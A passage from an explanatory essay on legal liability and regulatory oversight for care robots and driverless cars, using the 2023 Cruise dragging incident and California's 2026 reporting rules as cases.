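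*Employer liability*, by contrast, usually depends on a worker's mistake. If the operator carelessly approved the detour, her employer, the contractor, would have to pay. If nobody was careless, the resident may get nothing, since a robot isn't an employee and courts don't treat its turning as somebody's wrongful act. Injured workers are often better protected than residents, because many countries have compensation schemes that pay them regardless of fault.

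Some countries add criminal liability for managers. South Korean law allows a prison sentence of at least a year, or a fine of up to 1 billion won, for a senior manager after a fatal accident. A law-firm adviser quoted by ZDNet Korea expects prosecutors to use this law even when a humanoid robot's AI made the decision, arguing that the manager failed to remove a foreseeable risk. This puts the first reply to the responsibility gap into law. Until the planned safety standard for humanoids is ready, managers will find it hard to know in advance which precautions are enough.

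Under *strict operator liability*, the organisation that runs a dangerous machine must carry insurance and pay for the harm the machine causes, even if nobody made a mistake. Germany has long applied this rule to the keepers of cars. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed it for high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for a death or injury. The European Commission instead proposed a milder directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

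Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It may refuse or reduce the payment to a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. If this exception applied to care homes, it would penalise a home for refusing an unsafe update that the developer had labelled safety-critical, so someone independent would have to check the label.

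| System | Who pays the injured person | What she must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Manufacturer, software developer or importer | A defect that caused the harm | The company may dispute the defect for years |
| Employer liability | The employer of a careless worker | A worker's mistake | She may get nothing if nobody was careless |
| Strict operator liability | The deployer or its insurer | That the machine caused the harm | The deployer may not control the software |
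| British vehicle insurance | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Covers only certain road vehicles |

### Could the robot pay?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would themselves be responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The idea had a precedent in companies, which are already legal persons that can own property and be sued. It also seemed to get round the responsibility gap by giving victims a defendant even if no human was at fault.

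More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in a 2018 open letter, arguing that it overestimated what robots can do and that existing forms of legal personality don't fit them. The Commission didn't take up the proposal, and by 2020 the Parliament itself considered legal personality for AI unnecessary.

There is also the practical objection that a robot owns nothing, so somebody would have to put money into a fund for it. Compulsory insurance serves the same purpose without creating a new kind of legal person. If the fund were too small, the developer could protect its own money by naming the robot as the responsible party.

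Fining the robot would not deter anyone either. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make its target suffer. Champagne and Tonkens explain that a fine works on a company because it costs the people behind the company money. A fine on a robot would work only if it cost the robot's owner or developer money, and then the law may as well hold them liable directly.

### Sharing the cost of the fall

Suppose the care home is in the EU, the robot went on the market after the new directive took effect, and the resident's treatment, extra care and pain amount to €50,000.

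Under product liability, she could claim from the model's developer, from the robot's manufacturer if it had authorised the developer's updates, and from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. Each would be liable for the full €50,000, and they could divide it among themselves. A recording of the robot's turns before and after the update would be good evidence of a defect. The operator's approval wouldn't reduce the payment, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The developer would struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable, since a test with a person on the robot's arm would probably have revealed it. But the case could take years, and a resident in her late eighties might die before it ends.

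Under strict operator liability with compulsory insurance, the home's insurer would pay her the €50,000 once she showed that the robot had caused her fall. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer under the product rules. If it failed, it would bear the loss and probably raise the home's premium.

The developer was best able to prevent this fall, so it matters how much of the cost the developer pays. In the earlier example of 5,000 care robots, a faulty update caused ten extra falls a day. Suppose the average fall costs €5,000, because most residents are only bruised. The total is then €50,000 a day. If the developer pays all of it, a €100,000 test that would have caught the fault pays for itself in two days. If the homes pay, each loses an average of €10 a day, which it would hardly notice.

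Product liability therefore gives the right party a reason to act, but only if people claim. If one injured resident in ten claims, the developer's cost drops to €5,000 a day, and the test takes 20 days to pay for itself. Falls are common in care homes, so many families will never suspect the robot. An insurer that covers 1,000 of the homes would receive about two extra claims a day, so it would be more likely to notice the pattern than a family would, and it could afford to sue the developer.

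Operator liability also gives the home a reason to prevent the accidents it can control, by clearing the corridor, keeping a staff member close by during walks, and no longer using the robot for residents who are too unsteady. In the corridor case, the home's insurer would ideally pay the resident quickly and then recover the money from the developer. A leasing contract could prevent this by making the home give up its claims against the developer, so a law that introduces operator liability should make such terms invalid.

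## Who checks the supervisors?

If the resident's family made a claim over her fall, they would need a recording of how the robot turned before and after the update. The developer probably holds it, and handing it over could lead to a lawsuit, a recall or a lost contract. Any company that supervises its own robots has the same conflict of interest, because it keeps the records of its failures and loses money by reporting them. Even without lying, it may concentrate on the facts that clear it, as Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, did in 2023.

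### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

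Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company dealt with officials after the accident, and filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, including some who gave the briefings. But senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact. The company's approach was to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and wait for questions, without mentioning the dragging.

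| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed before that part; a full copy later the same day |
| California's DMV, which issues permits | Probably the full video, over a poor internet connection; nobody mentioned the dragging |
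| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services | No video at first; Cruise staff say the CPUC declined an offer to see it |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, without technical problems |

Only the last meeting went as Cruise says it intended. A fire official noticed that the car had stopped and moved again, and asked to see the video several more times. One of the officials then asked, "this car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" Cruise's staff said yes. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

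Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 11 October and first included it on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The agency had the video by then, but a regulator that receives many crash reports needs to be able to rely on the written account.

### What it cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports. The payments came later:

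- $112,500 to the CPUC, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding information, according to Claims Journal (2024); Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, with two years of extra reports on matters such as software updates and traffic violations.
- A $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.
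- $8 million to the injured woman in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the settlement. Losing the permit did far more damage to Cruise, which never regained permission to run without a human driver, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the robotaxi service. A regulator's power to close a business gives the company a strong reason both to drive safely and to hide accidents. The penalty for hiding an accident therefore has to be clearly worse than the penalty for reporting it.

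The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Yet in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The two aren't strictly incompatible, since a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial.

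Quinn Emanuel's investigation had gaps that an outside body might have filled. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but no regulators. Stanford CIS notes that some workers were unavailable after mass layoffs and that the document review was still going on. Two remote assistants in Arizona had apparently seen parts of the accident, and a colleague's notes quote one of them saying that "you could see and hear the bumps." Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after the layoffs, and one declined an interview while the other didn't respond. The CPUC relied on the firm's report anyway and declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation, according to SFist.

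### How often do remote staff intervene?

Outsiders know even less about day-to-day supervision. The central finding of a 2026 inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is that all seven driverless-vehicle companies refused to say how often their remote staff help the cars. The office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are. It was most concerned about Tesla, because Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars remotely. The companies may not want competitors to find out how mature their software is, but that would not justify withholding the figure from a regulator who would keep it confidential.

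An intervention rate would help a regulator check whether a company has enough remote staff. A sudden rise after an update would be an early warning.

Comparing companies is riskier, because one may count every question a car sends and another only the answers that change the car's plan. A low rate may also mean that cars don't ask when they should. Suppose two fleets each meet 20 situations in which they need help:

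| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary requests | 19 | 12 |
| Unnecessary requests | 21 | 3 |
| Total requests | 40 | 15 |
| Times a car needed help but didn't ask | 1 | 8 |

Fleet B looks much more autonomous but is probably more dangerous. If investors or officials reward fewer requests, fleet A's company can improve its score by programming its cars to make requests less readily. A regulator should therefore define what counts as a request, require companies to report the reasons for requests, and check a sample of trips with no requests.

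### California's new measures

California used to collect a similar figure. Companies that tested cars there had to report every *disengagement*, which is when the automated driving mode switched off because of a failure or because a person had to take over for safety. Companies operating under a commercial permit didn't have to report them, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

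The California DMV dropped these reports in April 2026, saying they included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The criticism is fair, because a company whose test drivers took over early could look worse than one whose drivers waited until the last moment.

The main replacement counts a takeover only if a test driver steps in because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking during tests, miles driven and *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. The DMV had previously learned of stalled cars from the news and social media.

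The new measures could still miss important failures. Uber's software had no obvious malfunction when it wrongly predicted Elaine Herzberg's path. If a test driver prevented a similar crash today, the company might argue that it had no system failure to report. If a driverless car blocks a lane for ten minutes until a remote assistant tells it how to continue, the stop doesn't count as an immobilization. Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 longer stops during San Francisco's power cut, but only those that ended with a person retrieving or driving the car would count.

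These reports also don't show how often remote assistants intervene. California could collect that number separately, broken down by reason, without using it to rank companies.

### Six instruments

Regulators have several ways to check a company, and most of them depend on records the company makes itself.

| Instrument | What it reveals | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Why the company thinks its machine is safe enough | The regulator, before it grants a permit | The company writes it |
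| Event recorder | What the machine detected and did around an accident | The company; investigators and courts if they can get the data | The company may hold the only copy |
| Incident report | Which accidents happen, and whether they form a pattern | The regulator, and the public if it publishes the reports | The company chooses what to describe |
| Register with identifiers | Who is behind a robot and, ideally, which software it runs | Regulators, police, and bystanders who can read the code | Goes out of date with each update |
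| Independent investigator | Why an accident happened, including the regulator's own mistakes | Everyone, once the findings are public | Takes few cases and may need a year or more |
| Power to restrict a fleet | Whether the company can show that it has fixed a problem | The regulator | Needs evidence from the other instruments |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. California now requires one for a permit. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it, according to the law firm Covington. Companies describe how their evidence supports the case but don't have to submit all the evidence. The developer of the care home's robot might claim that it won't unbalance a resident holding its arm, and support this with tests on people of different strength. The update would have invalidated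 those tests, so the developer would have had to repeat them.

An event recorder is only useful if outsiders can get the data. On the night of the Cruise collision, police agreed not to impound the company's car in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The full recording was ready by 2:14 a.m., but it was on Cruise's systems. A law could entitle investigators to take a complete copy directly from the vehicle. In a care home, they should get only the minutes around an accident, to protect residents' privacy.

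NHTSA requires an *incident report* to include a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. At the time of the Cruise collision, companies had to report certain crashes within a day and update the report on the tenth day. As part of its settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them. Checking a random sample of reports against the recordings would make such omissions riskier for companies.

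China requires identity codes for humanoids, but a register needs more information than that. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes recording the model version, the responsible provider and installer, the site, the type of task and the robot's operating hours. An inspector could then use the register to find every care home that had received the faulty update.

The NTSB is the best example of an independent investigator. It criticised Arizona's oversight of Uber, and it had little reason to protect the state because it doesn't issue permits itself. It also revealed that a remote assistant gave a wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Most countries have no comparable body for accidents with robots in homes and warehouses, and a fall there will seldom attract a national investigation. A small team that examined a sample of minor accidents might find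 more shared faults than one that investigated only fatal ones.

California's DMV previously had no formal penalty milder than suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the department persuaded the company to halve its fleet. It can now order such a cut, or require a person on board. A regulator is more likely to use a power that doesn't shut down the whole business. To get the restriction lifted, a company has to submit data on how it fixed the problem, which gives it a reason to be open.

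### One robot regulator or several?

Suppose a humanoid robot collects medicines from a pharmacy, crosses a public street to a care home and helps a resident do exercises after a hip operation. The city or a road authority may regulate it on the street, and a workplace inspectorate may regulate it inside the care home. A product safety authority is responsible for its design. If the manufacturer intends it for rehabilitation, it may also be a medical device, which another authority regulates.

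After a bad update, a robot might bump into a pedestrian, bruise a nurse and cause a patient to fall. Each accident could be reported to a different office, where it would look minor. A single robot regulator would see all three and could build a staff who understand the models that control robots. It would also be easier for injured people to find.

A single authority for robots would need to know about traffic, care work and rehabilitation as well as robots, or it would have to ask the authorities it was meant to replace. It would also have to decide whether a stairlift or an automatic door is a robot. And if it became too close to the industry, no other authority could object.

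The Cruise case supports both sides. City officials spotted what the DMV had missed, so having several authorities helped. But if all the authorities had shared one file on the accident, the DMV could have read about the dragging that same afternoon. It therefore seems better to keep the specialised authorities and give them a shared register, incident database and team of investigators. One authority should take the lead for each robot, so that a complaint about the humanoid isn't passed between four offices. Liu also wants to connect existing regimes instead of replacing them.

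### Are the rules coming too late?

Robots may spread faster than governments can respond. Liu calls this *governance lag* and divides it into three delays. Authorities take time to see where robots are working and what they change, then to act, and help then takes time to reach the people who lose out. He is mainly concerned with jobs, but the first two delays also affect safety. Once a general-purpose model works well enough, an update can bring a new ability to many workplaces at once, while each authority is still examining its own sector. The planned safety standard for humanoids in industry isn't due until about mid-2028, and companies already sell humanoids for the home.

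Liu concedes that there is little data on how widely such robots are used, and that the need for capital, certification and installation may slow their adoption. The lack of data makes the lag harder to measure, but it also supports his call for companies to report where they use robots. He expects some companies to manipulate their figures, so he wants outside checks on the data.

The usual reply is that detailed rules written early may lock in the wrong design. A law requiring every robot's stop button to cut the power would have made sense for factory arms, but it would make two-legged robots fall over. Once manufacturers have built and certified products around such a rule, they may resist changing it. Liu also discusses this trade-off, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear.

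Some authorities avoid prescribing a design. California's DMV says that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks companies to explain which methods they used. Singapore combines formal rules with test districts, and speakers at a summit there in May 2026 favoured continuous testing and monitoring over one-time certification alone, MLex (2026) reports. Flexibility can also leave companies unsure what will satisfy a regulator. California's DMV must decide whether a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the regulations don't define the term.

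The argument about bad early rules is strongest against rules that fix designs or staffing ratios. It is much weaker against duties to report accidents, keep recordings and register software versions, which would apply whether a humanoid has legs or wheels. Governments can introduce those duties now and use the information they collect to decide which detailed rules they need.

### Firefighters, nurses and neighbours

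Cities often notice problems before the regulator does. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority cited emergency calls about stalled driverless cars in opposing a citywide Waymo service. Some cars had blocked traffic for hours, according to the California State Assembly. The calls probably covered only a fraction of the stops, since many happened late at night and few people would call 911 about a stalled car. A city can collect this evidence without data from the company, but it needs a right to have the regulator consider it.

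Such evidence can easily end up back with the company, as happens with California's police notices for driverless cars. An officer leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how they could check that a notice arrived. Sending a copy directly would fix this at almost no cost.

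Workers see what happens between accidents. A contractor at the scene of the Cruise collision photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and the pictures were in the company's database before the briefings. In a care home, nurses might notice that residents have stumbled more often since the last update. Workers need a way to report such things outside the company, and protection from dismissal if they do. Unions can help, though they may also want to protect jobs. California's Teamsters, for example, have promised legal action against the state's new rules, which allow heavy driverless trucks.

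Bystanders can film a robot and report it, but they don't see everything. The San Francisco fire department's first statement on the Cruise collision left out the Nissan. This omission helped spread the false story that Cruise had caused the accident. An investigator would have to check a neighbour's video against the robot's recording. The neighbour needs a code she can read on the robot and a public office to send the video to. Otherwise, she can only send it to the company or post it on social media.
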